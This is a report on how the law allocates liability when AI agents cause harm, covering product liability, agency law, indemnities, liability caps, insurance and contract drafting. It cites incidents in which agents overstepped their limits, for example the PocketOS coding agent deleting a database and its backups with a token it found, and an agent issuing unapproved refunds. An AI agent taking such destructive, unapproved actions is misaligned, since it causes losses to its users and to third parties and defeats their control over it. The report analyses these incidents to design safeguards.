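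Some courts look instead at what went wrong. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the death of her son, who had used a chatbot app. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. A claim over an agent that deletes files without asking seems to fit the design category well, because it concerns what the software did.

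American law recognizes manufacturing, design and warning defects. A manufacturing defect means that one item departed from its intended design, which is hard to apply to software when every customer uses the same version. A warning defect means that the instructions or warnings were inadequate. A vendor can answer that it told its customers the agent might delete files, even though the injured third party never saw that warning.

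The remaining type, a design defect, is the most promising for a third party. In many states, the claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design, such as one that requires confirmation before destructive actions. The claimant's burden is lighter in California. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This shift in the burden of proof matters in agent cases because the vendor has the test results.

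Even so, product liability usually excludes purely financial loss, like negligence. A stranger whom a badly designed agent overcharged would still need another claim.

British law is narrower. The taskforce believes that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, such as a car. Someone harmed by a hosted agent would therefore have to prove negligence. This may change, as the Law Commission is reviewing the rules. Its consultation paper, *Product liability*, was published in October 2026 and is open for responses until January 14, 2027.

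### The EU Product Liability Directive

EU Directive 2024/2853, which replaces rules from 1985, expressly makes software a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. It covers products that a company places on the market or puts into service after December 9, 2026. The old rules still apply to earlier products, but a vendor that substantially modifies an existing agent after that date may well have created a new product covered by the directive.

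The injured person must prove that they suffered damage, that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers, among other things, how the vendor presented the product and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the court also considers the product's ability to keep learning after its release. If a vendor advertised that its agent always asks before deleting files, an injured person could use the advertisement as evidence of the safety they were entitled to expect, even if the customer's contract has a merger clause.

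The directive also makes these facts easier to prove. A court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link was likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

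A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable as the manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) emphasizes. The model developer can also be liable if its model was a defective component, and the injured person can then claim the full amount from either company. A business that only uses the agent is not liable under the directive unless it has substantially modified the agent.

No contract can exclude or limit this liability to the injured person. The new rules also drop the 1985 rules' €500 threshold for property damage and no longer let states cap total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products. But a vendor can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defense. This would be difficult to prove for an unapproved deletion, given how many public reports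 there have been of agents deleting data.

The largest limitation is that only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. Injury includes medically recognized psychological harm. Property doesn't qualify if it is used only for work, and data doesn't qualify if it is used for work at all, even if its owner also uses it privately.

| What the agent does | Can the person claim under the directive? |
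|---|---|
| Turns off the heating, so a pipe bursts and floods a home | Yes |
| Deletes a family's only copies of its photos | Yes, for any resulting financial loss; national law decides about distress |
| Deletes photos that the family can restore free of charge | Probably not, as there is no financial loss |
| Deletes a freelance designer's client files | No, because the data is professional |
| Spends a consumer's savings on the wrong shares | No, because the loss is purely financial |
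| Sends private messages to a stranger | Not for the breach of privacy alone, though data protection law may help |
| Deletes a company's production database | No, because a company is not a natural person |

Most incidents with public details would therefore fall outside the directive. ActuIA points to JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses an AI agent causes, and the directive does not change that. Businesses have to rely on contracts and national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based AI claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In October 2026, Stanciuc reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

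The deadline for member states to put the directive into national law is December 9, 2026. Germany's new law takes effect that day and covers apps, software, AI systems and consumers' data losses (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). If a state misses the deadline, an injured person there cannot sue a vendor under the directive, because directives bind governments, not private companies. National courts would still have to interpret existing law consistently with the directive as far as possible, and the injured person might also have a claim against the state for the delay.

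### Is an AI agent anyone's legal agent?

Outsiders would have another way to recover damages if the law treated an AI agent like an employee. An employer normally has to pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. This rule, called vicarious liability, is part of agency law, which covers people (agents) who act for others (principals).

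Deborah DeMott, who led the writing of an influential American summary of agency law, rejects the comparison between AI agents and legal agents in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). Legal agency requires two persons who both consent to the relationship, and the agent can be liable with its own assets. Software can neither consent nor be liable in this way. DeMott concludes that an AI agent is a tool that a developer creates and a user deploys, and "not the common law agent of either". Mik (2026) reviews her argument in *A Warning on Agentic AI*.

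On this view, a third party has to show that the developer or the user was at fault, or bring a product liability claim. If an agent causes harm even though everyone took reasonable care and the software had no defect, the third party normally bears the loss. The taskforce reaches a similar result under English law. According to Mishcon de Reya, it reasons that vicarious liability requires another person who is liable for the harm, and an AI is not a person.

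DeMott would still let courts borrow from agency law when a business presents its AI system as authorized to deal with outsiders. Suppose a retailer tells its agent to buy ten chairs and the agent orders 1,000. A supplier that reasonably believed the order was authorized, and had no way to know about the private instruction, could hold the retailer to the order. Mik reaches the same result more directly by treating the agent as the tool the retailer uses to place orders. She also doubts that people dealing with a company's bot think of it as separate from the company.

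The disagreement matters more when a case depends on what the user knew. The law often treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows. DeMott warns that applying this rule to AI could treat companies as knowing everything their systems had processed, although it would simplify litigation. If an agent had read a notice that a server belonged to someone else, for example, its user might be treated as knowing this. Mik doubts that information in a model's weights is knowledge in the relevant sense, and such information would also be difficult to extract. A notice in the agent's logs would be easier to prove.

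Others find more use in agency law without necessarily treating the software as a person. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) combines agency law with the economic theory of delegation. Kolt's example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The instruction leaves open which methods the agent may use, when it should ask permission and whether it can delegate to other agents. A business that delegates to people can usually monitor, reward and punish them. Kolt argues that these controls may not work for software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret, so he calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support liability.

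A court that followed this reasoning would probably ask who had the information and control needed to prevent the harm. A vendor that concealed its agent's activity from users would pay more, and so would a customer that gave the agent vague instructions and broad access. This test is more flexible than vicarious liability but less predictable.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, oppose applying agency law directly to AI agents. They use it to identify problems for engineers to prevent, such as agents exceeding their authority or acting disloyally. Many of their proposed solutions involve application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to make requests of each other. For example, a pizza chain's API could reject an order for a thousand pizzas, no matter why the agent placed it. They also want AI agents to be trained to follow something like a human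 agent's duty of loyalty.

Their argument is about design, but it has consequences for liability. If such controls become standard, a vendor that leaves them out will look careless, or its product will look defective. The same goes for the company that receives the request. If its API accepts an absurd order, or deletes a database without confirmation, a court may reduce the company's damages because it was careless too.

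*A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* would still extend vicarious liability to machines, but that would not necessarily make vendors pay. The customer sets the agent's tasks and benefits from them, so the customer would be a more natural principal than the vendor. A small business might then be liable for harm it could not have prevented, while its contract limited how much it could recover from the vendor.

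The law already produces that result in a few settings. A hospital, for example, cannot delegate its duty to protect its patients. The taskforce considers that an English hospital could be liable for a fault in another company's AI tool even if the hospital had taken every reasonable precaution.

A vendor is a company, so it can be a legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, which sold AI software for screening candidates, had acted as the employers' agent and was liable for discrimination. The decision concerned anti-discrimination law, but it gives outsiders a way to sue a vendor directly when employers have delegated some of their decision-making to it.

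### California's AB 316

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used AI from raising the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to the model developer, the vendor and the customer.

None of them is automatically liable. The third party must still prove every part of its claim, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame another company. A vendor cannot defend itself by saying that the agent decided on its own to delete the files, but it can argue that it had restricted the agent to reading files and that an unknown flaw in another company's software defeated the restriction. In practice, this shifts the argument from the agent's choice to the precautions that people took.

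AB 316 also leaves the rule on purely financial loss in place, and it does not stop companies from deciding by contract which of them will ultimately pay.

### How an indemnity returns the judgment to the customer

Suppose a company pays a vendor $10,000 a month for an agent that manages its office building. The agent turns on the sprinklers and destroys $2 million of inventory belonging to the shop downstairs. The shop has no contract with either company. It sues both, and a court finds the vendor 70% at fault and the customer 30%. The vendor also spends $200,000 on its defense.

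Without an indemnity, the vendor would bear $1.4 million of the judgment and the customer $600,000. But the contract requires the customer to cover any claim against the vendor related to the agent's output, in wording similar to OpenAI's 2025 business agreement. If that clause applies, the vendor can recover its $1.4 million and its legal costs from the customer, who then pays $2.2 million in total, although the court found the customer responsible for less than a third of the damage.

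The cap typically makes an exception for indemnities, so it doesn't help the customer, but it does help the vendor. If the shop had sued only the customer and collected the full $2 million, the customer could probably have recovered no more than $120,000, a year's fees, from the vendor. An English statute lets one wrongdoer claim a contribution from another, but it leaves contract terms about contribution in force.

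The customer's best defense against an indemnity claim by the vendor may be the vendor's own negligence. American courts are often reluctant to apply an indemnity to the protected party's own negligence unless the wording is clear. Texas courts require the contract to say so expressly. In California, a general clause that doesn't mention the vendor's negligence may not cover a vendor that actively contributed to the harm. Under Anthropic's narrower business terms, the customer could also argue that it complied with the usage policy and that the claim did not relate to its inputs.

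The EU directive does not prevent this transfer. It stops a vendor from using a contract to reduce what it owes an injured person, but generally leaves businesses free to divide the cost between themselves, subject to national law. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights says in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, which are often less able to prevent the harm.

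An indemnity is worth only what the customer can pay. The table shows what happens if the customer has $500,000 and no other creditors. The result depends on whether the law makes each defendant liable for the whole judgment, as California does for economic losses, or only for its own share.

| | Shop receives | Vendor pays, after reimbursement | Customer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No indemnity, both can pay | $2 million | $1.6 million | $600,000 |
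| Indemnity, both can pay | $2 million | $0 | $2.2 million |
| Indemnity, customer has $500,000, vendor liable for the whole judgment | $2 million | $1.7 million | $500,000 |
| Indemnity, customer has $500,000, vendor liable only for its share | About $1.54 million | About $1.24 million | $500,000 |

If the vendor is liable for everything, the shop recovers its full loss, and the vendor bears whatever its customer cannot cover. The shop does worse in the last row, where it collects $1.4 million from the vendor and is still owed $600,000 by the customer. The indemnity gives the vendor a $1.6 million claim against the same customer. If they share the customer's $500,000 in proportion to their claims, the shop gets about $136,000 and the vendor about $364,000. Without the indemnity, which is in a contract the shop never signed, the shop would have received all $500,000, or about $364,000 more.

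## Can a fixed or capped payment price catastrophic or irreversible harm?

Service credits and capped payments suit small failures that happen often enough for a vendor to predict their cost. They give the vendor little reason to prevent a very large loss, and money can't undo some of the harm agents cause. Removing the cap would help only up to the amount the vendor could pay.

### The case for caps

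A hypothetical vendor has 10,000 customers, each paying $120,000 a year. Each customer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $4 million because of the agent, so the vendor can expect about ten such losses a year. Paying for them in full would cost $40 million, or $4,000 per customer. If the contract caps each payment at twelve months' fees, the vendor pays $1.2 million, or $120 per customer, and can charge less.

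The cap also makes the vendor's bill predictable. If the losses are independent of each other, more than 20 will occur in a single year less than once every 500 years, so the vendor will almost never owe more than $2.4 million in a year. Without a cap, one customer that had connected the agent to something worth $500 million could cost the vendor more than all the others combined.

One argument for capping the vendor's liability is that the customer decides which systems the agent can reach and whether to keep a backup out of its reach. The vendor usually sees neither choice, so if it bore the full loss, it would have to charge careful and careless customers the same price. Customers who expected full compensation would also have less reason to pay for backups, which economists call moral hazard. But courts can already encourage customers to be careful without a cap, by refusing damages for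 losses they could reasonably have avoided.

A customer with more at stake could in principle buy a higher cap. In this example, full cover is worth $3,880 a year more than the standard cap, about 3% of the fee. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that parties with full information can allocate responsibility efficiently by contract. It makes an exception for harm to third parties, who take no part in the bargain.

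Customers rarely seem to buy a higher cap. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites Common Paper's data on 16,140 business software agreements signed between June 2025 and June 2026. 99% of the agreements set the cap as a multiple of fees, and 96% of those set it at exactly one times fees. Many of the parties may have started from Common Paper's own template, which would explain some of the uniformity. But their potential losses must vary far more than their caps do.

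One likely reason is that customers don't know the risk. A customer that can't tell whether its chance of a loss is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50 can't judge whether $3,880 is a good price. People also tend to buy too little insurance against rare, very large losses, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a review of the economics of liability and insurance. Trout works for a company that insures AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

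### How a cap weakens deterrence

Suppose a safeguard costs a vendor $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $200 million loss from 2% to 1%. The expected loss falls from $4 million a year to $2 million, so the safeguard is worth $2 million a year to society, twice what it costs. But if the vendor's contracts cap its total liability at $5 million, its expected payments fall only from $100,000 a year to $50,000, so it would spend $1 million to save $50,000.

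The safeguard would pay for itself only if the cap were at least $100 million, assuming the vendor pays every time the loss occurs. If customers could prove their claims only half the time, the vendor would need to be liable for the full $200 million.

Other pressures, such as customer demand, might still persuade the vendor to buy the safeguard. Suppose 1,000 customers would share the $200 million loss equally. The vendor's capped payment would leave each of them $195,000 short, so reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth $1,950 a year to each. The safeguard costs $1,000 per customer, so an informed customer would pay for it. But customers can't easily check whether a safeguard works, and a rival without one can claim to have one and charge less.

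Competition can make the problem worse. Trout points out that safety research is largely a fixed cost, so a company with fewer customers gets a smaller return on it. If five vendors, each with 200 customers, had to develop the safeguard separately, it would be worth only $390,000 to each vendor's customers. None of the vendors would build it, although all would benefit from sharing the cost of developing it.

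Reputation matters most to a vendor that expects a long and profitable future. With $5 million of liability at stake, the safeguard would be worth buying only if this vendor also expected the accident to cost it at least $95 million in future profits. A startup that may run out of money next year has much less to lose. Trout discusses a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which companies take too little care if their main risk of failure is poor sales, and may take too much if it is liability. Reputation also encourages care only if people blame the right company, and in incidents like the PocketOS deletion, several companies could be blamed.

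The cap doesn't limit claims by third parties. If outsiders suffered $50 million of the $200 million loss and could sue for it, the vendor would have $55 million at stake, which makes the safeguard worth $550,000 a year to it. That is less than the safeguard costs, but another $45 million in lost future profits would make up the difference. Third-party losses don't add to the vendor's exposure if the outsiders lost only money and have no claim in negligence, or if a customer must indemnify the vendor and can pay.

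Trout concludes that liability generally matters less for harm to a company's own customers than for harm to strangers, since customers can refuse to buy a dangerous product or demand a lower price. The simplest models behind this view assume that customers know the risk. His example of a catastrophe for a customer is a coding agent that introduces a bug into the customer's technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns. Most of the people affected would be strangers to the vendor who could not have bargained over the risk.

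### Losses unrelated to fees

Two customers might each pay $10,000 a month, one for an agent that drafts advertisements and the other for an agent that manages a payroll database. Both would have the same liability cap, though the second could lose a hundred times as much.

Many vendors charge by how much work the agent does, which makes fees an even worse guide to risk. Deleting a database takes one short command and uses almost no computing time. A customer that runs an agent all day on harmless tasks therefore gets a higher cap than one that occasionally uses an agent on its most important system. If the vendor halves its prices, the cap also halves, even though the database is worth as much as before.

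A liability cap doesn't have to depend on fees. *The Institutional Window* cites German law, which caps auditors' liability for ordinary negligence according to the type of company they audit: €1.5 million for ordinary limited companies, €4 million for banks and insurers, and €16 million for public-interest companies active in the capital markets. Company type is a crude measure of how much an error could cost, but it's a better one than the auditor's fee.

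### Rare losses that dominate the average

Suppose a vendor's agent causes 1,000 incidents. In 990 of them the customer loses $10,000, in nine it loses $1 million, and in one it loses $200 million. The losses total $218.9 million, and 91% of that comes from the largest incident.

With a cap of $120,000, the vendor compensates 99% of these customers in full but pays only $11.1 million, about 5% of the damage. A vendor could truthfully advertise that it had fully compensated nearly every customer its agent had harmed, yet have very little reason to prevent the worst incident.

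The vendor may also be unable to estimate the average loss. After 100 incidents of this kind, there is about a 90% chance that it hasn't yet seen the $200 million loss. Without that loss, the average is about $19,000 per incident, but the true average is about $219,000. Waiting for more data may not help much, because the vendor will probably have changed the model several times by then. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a summary of a study of insurance for agents, warns that traditional actuarial methods will struggle to keep up with the technology.

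### One fault, many customers

The earlier argument that caps make a vendor's bill predictable relied on losses being independent. Suppose instead that all 10,000 of the vendor's customers use the same model, and that once in a thousand years, on average, a faulty update destroys $4 million of value at every one of them. The long-run average is still ten losses a year. But in the year of the faulty update, the vendor would owe $40 billion without the cap, and even with the cap it would owe $1.2 billion, its entire revenue for that year.

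If every customer can claim up to twelve months' fees, the vendor's maximum liability is twelve months' revenue. Few companies could pay that, so many customers might not get even the capped amount.

The faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 is the obvious precedent. Delta is still suing over it, while United's cyber insurer has told a federal court that third parties already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. The insurer has an interest in saying this because it is trying to avoid paying United.

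A fault might also affect several vendors at once, even if they use different models. The best experimental evidence is in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus. They asked coding agents from several companies to write the same program, a missile-launch calculation that researchers had given to human programmers in the 1980s. They then ran the 48 programs that passed an initial test on a million random inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more should have failed on the same input about 115 times, but this happened 429 times. Many shared errors came from especially difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions.

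Mixing the programs still reduced failures, from an average of 387 to 131 when Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three. About two-thirds of the groups never failed. These were calculation errors, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that delete things. But *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also cites findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. A customer that has a second vendor's agent check the first is safer than one with no check, but not by as much as it may assume.

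Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that a study by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, describes a severe AI event that causes about $100 billion in direct losses. The figure comes from a scenario rather than a forecast, and the company sells insurance for agents. A broker quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* says insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a thousand losses at once.

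### Harm that money cannot undo

If an agent destroys something replaceable, the right payment is fairly easy to find. According to a survey of the economics of tort damages on FindLaw, the efficient award in the standard model is the item's market price. The victim can buy a replacement, and whoever caused the loss bears its full cost. No single rule is best for every kind of harm, according to the survey, and the best rule depends partly on whether the thing is replaceable.

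Harm to secrets and unique data is harder to price. If an agent emails a company's unpublished designs to a competitor, a court may order the competitor not to use them, but it can't make the competitor's engineers forget what they read. If an agent destroys 20 years of records from a medical study, money can pay for a new study but can't recover observations of the same patients when they were younger. An estimate of what a buyer would have paid for the designs or records is at least a starting point for compensation, and it will usually be unrelated to the agent's subscription fee.

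Death is the clearest case of a loss that no payment can compensate for, but economists can put a price on a small risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. A vendor could use that figure to decide which safeguards are worth buying, even though none of those people would agree to die for $10 million.

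A large enough payment can therefore deter harm that it can't compensate for. A $120,000 cap is about 1% of that $10 million. If the agent kills someone who isn't a party to the contract, the cap doesn't bind that person's family.

### Why removing the cap is not enough

A company can't pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this limit affects safety. In his example, someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it can lose only $100 million.

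The simplest version of the model, for a company that doesn't mind risk, takes two lines. If the company spends *x* on care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident and *L* is the loss, the best level of care for society minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*

A company whose assets *A* are smaller than *L*, and which must pay whenever it causes an accident, instead minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *A*

A liability cap and a company's assets both limit how much it can lose, and the lower of the two sets the maximum. Suppose the vendor in the deterrence example has no cap but only $50 million in assets. The $1 million safeguard reduces its expected liability by 1% of $50 million, or $500,000, so the vendor still won't buy it.

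Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. If a court would treat the safeguard as part of proper care, buying it would remove the vendor's entire 2% risk of having to pay $50 million. Removing that risk is worth $1 million, just enough to cover the safeguard's cost. If the vendor had to pay regardless of care, it would need $100 million in assets for the safeguard to break even. Negligence works this well only if courts can tell what proper care was, which is hard when few people outside the company understand its safeguards.

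Shavell's model assumes that victims can do nothing to prevent the accident. That fits a stranger whose server an agent attacks, but customers control permissions and backups, which is the best argument for caps. The model is therefore a better guide to third-party harm than to a deletion that an ordinary backup would have made harmless.

Trout reports that studies of environmental liability, including one on drilling, found strong evidence that companies take less care when they couldn't pay for the damage. He takes $20 billion to be roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. He thinks Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay that much, but most startups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have to rely on investors to put in more money after the disaster. His figures are from 2025, and the startups' finances change quickly. Even a company that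 could pay $20 billion might not be able to pay for the $100 billion scenario.

Many agent vendors are far smaller than these companies. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) observes that companies selling AI legal services are often at an early stage, with potential liability far above their assets. A customer that negotiates an unlimited claim against such a vendor may gain very little. If the vendor has $3 million and causes $200 million of damage, its customers will recover less than 2% of their losses on average, regardless of their contract terms.

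A catastrophe could be so large that no court could enforce a judgment for it. LawAI argues that ordinary compensation can make companies bear insurable risks but not the risk of such a catastrophe. Proposals for punitive damages after near misses and for compulsory insurance are therefore meant to make companies pay before a catastrophe happens.

### Would courts enforce a larger fixed payment?

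Instead of a higher cap, a customer could ask for liquidated damages, such as a fixed sum each time the agent deletes something without approval. The customer wouldn't have to prove its loss, which would have helped the firm that received £1 in *Lumley Baxter v. Aviva*. But courts won't enforce the sum if they regard it as a penalty.

For sales of goods in the United States, section 2-718 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a contract fix damages at a sum that is reasonable in light of the anticipated or actual harm, the difficulty of proving loss and the lack of another adequate remedy (New York State Senate, *Liquidation or Limitation of Damages; Deposits*). An unreasonably large sum is void. The official comments add that a court might strike out an unreasonably small sum as unconscionable (Hawaii State Legislature, *Comments to Official Text*). California's Civil Code makes such clauses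 easier to enforce in business contracts, because the party challenging the sum must prove that it was unreasonable when the parties signed.

English law gives the customer more freedom to set a payment above its likely loss. Under the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), a payment for breach is a penalty only if it is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" in having the promise kept. In *ParkingEye v Beavis*, decided in the same judgment, a driver had to pay £85 for overstaying in a free car park. The operator had lost nothing, but it had a legitimate interest in managing the spaces. A payment may aim to deter a breach but not simply to punish it, according to a case summary in Estates Gazette. CMS's *Supreme Court clarifies the position on penalty clauses* cautions that, for a straightforward damages clause, the customer's interest will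 rarely go beyond compensation.

If restoring a production database typically costs about $300,000, courts in England and the United States would probably enforce a promise to pay $300,000 for each unapproved deletion of one. They would be much less likely to enforce a promise to pay $5 million for any unapproved deletion, since the customer would get the same amount for a test file as for its main database. A hospital might be able to defend a large sum for deleted patient records in England, where it could point to its interest in treating patients safely. In the United States, it would have to show that the sum was a reasonable estimate of harm.

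These rules can prevent a payment from being large enough to deter. Suppose the customer loses $300,000 but could prove that the agent was responsible only half the time. The payment would have to be $600,000 for the vendor to bear the full cost on average, and an American court might reject it as twice the actual loss. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, expresses the conflict as three conditions on a payment *P* for a loss *v*:

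- It must be at least *v* ÷ *θ*, where *θ* is the chance of proving the failure, or it won't fully compensate the customer on average.
- It must be no more than the vendor can pay, or the promise isn't credible.
- It must be no more than *m* × *v*, where *m* is the largest multiple of the loss that courts will enforce.

Bauer argues that *m* is about one in the United States, so no payment can meet all three conditions unless proof is certain. It may be higher in England, and German merchants can't ask a court to reduce a negotiated penalty. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, focuses mainly on payments that would show a provider has kept its human oversight working. He knows of no court that has recognized this as a legitimate interest, and his model uses assumed values, not data from real contracts.

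A vendor may be able to avoid England's penalty rule through careful drafting, because the rule covers only payments for breach of contract. The vendor could promise to pay $5 million whenever its agent deletes a production database, whether or not anyone has breached the contract. This might not work, because courts look at a clause's substance as well as its wording. The promise would also closely resemble insurance, which companies usually need a license to sell.

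Even a vendor that offered the payment voluntarily could later argue that it is a penalty. A company that wanted to keep its customers would hesitate to do that, but a liquidator collecting money for the company's creditors would not.

### Which harms a preset payment can cover

The table assumes that the contract covers the agent's conduct at all, which many don't.

| Harm | Payment tied to fees | Larger preset payment |
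|---|---|---|
| Downtime and small, frequent mistakes | Usually adequate | Rarely needed |
| Deleted data that the customer can restore | Too low for many customers | Works if it follows the cost of restoration |
| A very large loss at one customer | No | Only if the vendor or an insurer can pay it |
| The same fault at many customers | No; even the capped total could bankrupt the vendor | Not from the vendor's own assets |
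| Leaked secrets or unique data | No | Can deter and partly compensate, but not restore |
| Death or serious injury | No | Can encourage safeguards, but no sum makes up for the harm |
| A catastrophe larger than the vendor's assets | No | No |

The parties have to choose the payment before they know what kind of harm it will need to cover. PocketOS's deleted records looked irreplaceable until its cloud provider restored them, and no one could have predicted that when setting the coding agent's price.

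## Can better contracts, guarantees and insurance close the gap?

A customer with bargaining power can close much of the gap for an ordinary database deletion by negotiating a few clauses and keeping backups that the agent can't reach. Few customers seem to get those clauses, though, and today's insurance is far too small for the largest losses.

In the worked example from earlier sections, a coding agent that costs $10,000 a month deletes a company's database and backups. The company loses $4 million, including $300,000 to restore the data, and recovers at most $120,000 under standard terms.

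Most of the drafting advice below comes from law firms, which advise one side in a deal. A guide for customers lists everything a customer could ask for, and the vendor's lawyers would tell their client to refuse much of it.

### Promises about what the agent will not do

A higher liability cap doesn't help a customer that can't prove a breach, so the customer first needs a promise about the agent's conduct. *Agentic AI contracts*, a response to the PocketOS deletion by the Australian law firm Lander & Rogers, suggests adding a "prohibited actions list" to the technical specifications. The list would cover deleting data, changing security settings and altering audit logs. After a deletion, the customer could point to the list instead of searching the documentation for a statement that the agent had contradicted.

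The firm also recommends "negative testing" before the customer accepts the agent, to check that it refuses commands such as deletion unless a person approves them. The tests need many runs to catch rare failures. An agent that makes an unapproved deletion in 0.4% of runs has a 67% chance of completing 100 test runs without making any. The customer would need about 750 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

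Vendors resist unconditional promises because they can't guarantee how a model will behave. Lander & Rogers expects them to refuse blanket liability for an agent's actions, just as they refuse to guarantee that a system is secure. But the firm thinks they may accept liability for failing to do things they control, such as monitoring and testing.

Vendors might therefore more realistically make promises about the software around the model. For example, a vendor could promise that its product will block any command to delete a listed database until a named person approves it. Ordinary code can do that, and a failure would be a clear breach. Such a block would have helped PocketOS only if it also covered commands sent directly to the cloud provider with a token the agent had found.

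Lander & Rogers would also require a designated person to approve in writing any new database or tool before the agent gets access to it. A vendor that adds capabilities remotely would have to notify the customer and reverse any change the customer had not approved. These requirements could have kept Replit's agent away from live data during development work. They wouldn't stop an agent from using a credential it finds by itself, so the list of prohibited actions should cover that too.

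Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) goes further, proposing that the vendor sell finished work, as an outsourcing company does, instead of access to software, and take responsibility for the work's quality. A deletion would then count as defective work by a contractor. Vendors would presumably charge more for taking on a risk they now leave to customers. If a vendor refuses, the law firm suggests adding error and accuracy rates to the SLA, but a single catastrophic deletion would barely change those rates.

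### Duties during and after an incident

Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* describes a "kill-switch" right, which lets the customer suspend the agent immediately even if the vendor disagrees. This right could have limited the damage in the earlier example of a retailer whose agent issued hundreds of refunds overnight, if someone had been watching. It would not have helped PocketOS, whose database was gone in nine seconds. Foley & Lardner's *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions* adds that the contract should specify who bears the loss if the override doesn't work.

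Another option is to run the agent in "shadow mode" for a trial period, alongside the existing process but without affecting live decisions. If the agent issued a deletion command, nothing would be deleted, and the customer could see the attempt. But the customer waits longer for the benefits, and a rare mistake may not appear during the trial.

Customers also need records. After an agent deletes data, logs could show whether a safeguard failed or the customer had switched it off. Lander & Rogers would require the vendor to keep logs of the agent's actions and reasoning steps for a fixed period and let the customer inspect them. According to Faegre Drinker, cloud software contracts typically let the vendor audit the customer for license compliance but don't give the customer a right to audit the vendor's system. Vendors have a reason to resist keeping and sharing logs, since these might help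 prove gross negligence.

A duty to keep backups could be worth more than any change to the liability cap. Lander & Rogers thinks vendors may agree to keep more up-to-date backups. PocketOS at first had only a three-month-old copy, whereas a daily copy outside the agent's reach would have left at most a day's records missing. But the vendor of a coding agent often doesn't host the customer's database, and it may not want to hold a copy that could leak. The customer can usually arrange the backup itself and ask the vendor for something cheaper to provide, such as free access to engineers and logs within a few hours of an incident.

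### Raising the limits

Foley & Lardner advises manufacturers to negotiate realistic caps, exceptions to the exclusion of consequential loss, and an indemnity for third-party claims. The worked example shows why a customer should negotiate the cap and the exclusion together. In every row of the table, the company has proved a breach, and each row adds a term to those above it.

| Terms | Most the company could recover |
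|---|---|
| Standard terms, if the arbitrator treats restoration as excluded "loss of data" | $0 |
| The contract defines the cost of restoring data as direct loss | $120,000 |
| A separate $1 million cap applies to loss caused by the agent | $300,000 |
| The exclusion of consequential loss does not apply to that loss | $1 million |
| No cap applies if the agent acted outside its authority | $4 million |

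Of these changes, the definition of direct loss should be the easiest to obtain, because the vendor's usual cap still applies. Raising the cap alone adds only $180,000, because the rest of the loss is consequential. Vendors have more reason to resist the last two changes, which could expose them to losses that depend entirely on the customer's business.

The final row also depends on what "authority" means. If it means technical access, an agent with administrator rights can delete anything without exceeding its authority. The contract should instead list what the agent may do. Foley & Lardner suggests requiring the agent to ask a person before exceeding set limits on dollar values, quantities and routing changes.

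The vendor might object that a customer could write a rule the product was never built to follow, then claim unlimited damages when the agent broke it. One compromise would be to remove the liability cap only when the agent gets past a restriction the product was supposed to enforce. PocketOS might not have qualified, because its safety rules were instructions to the agent rather than restrictions built into the product.

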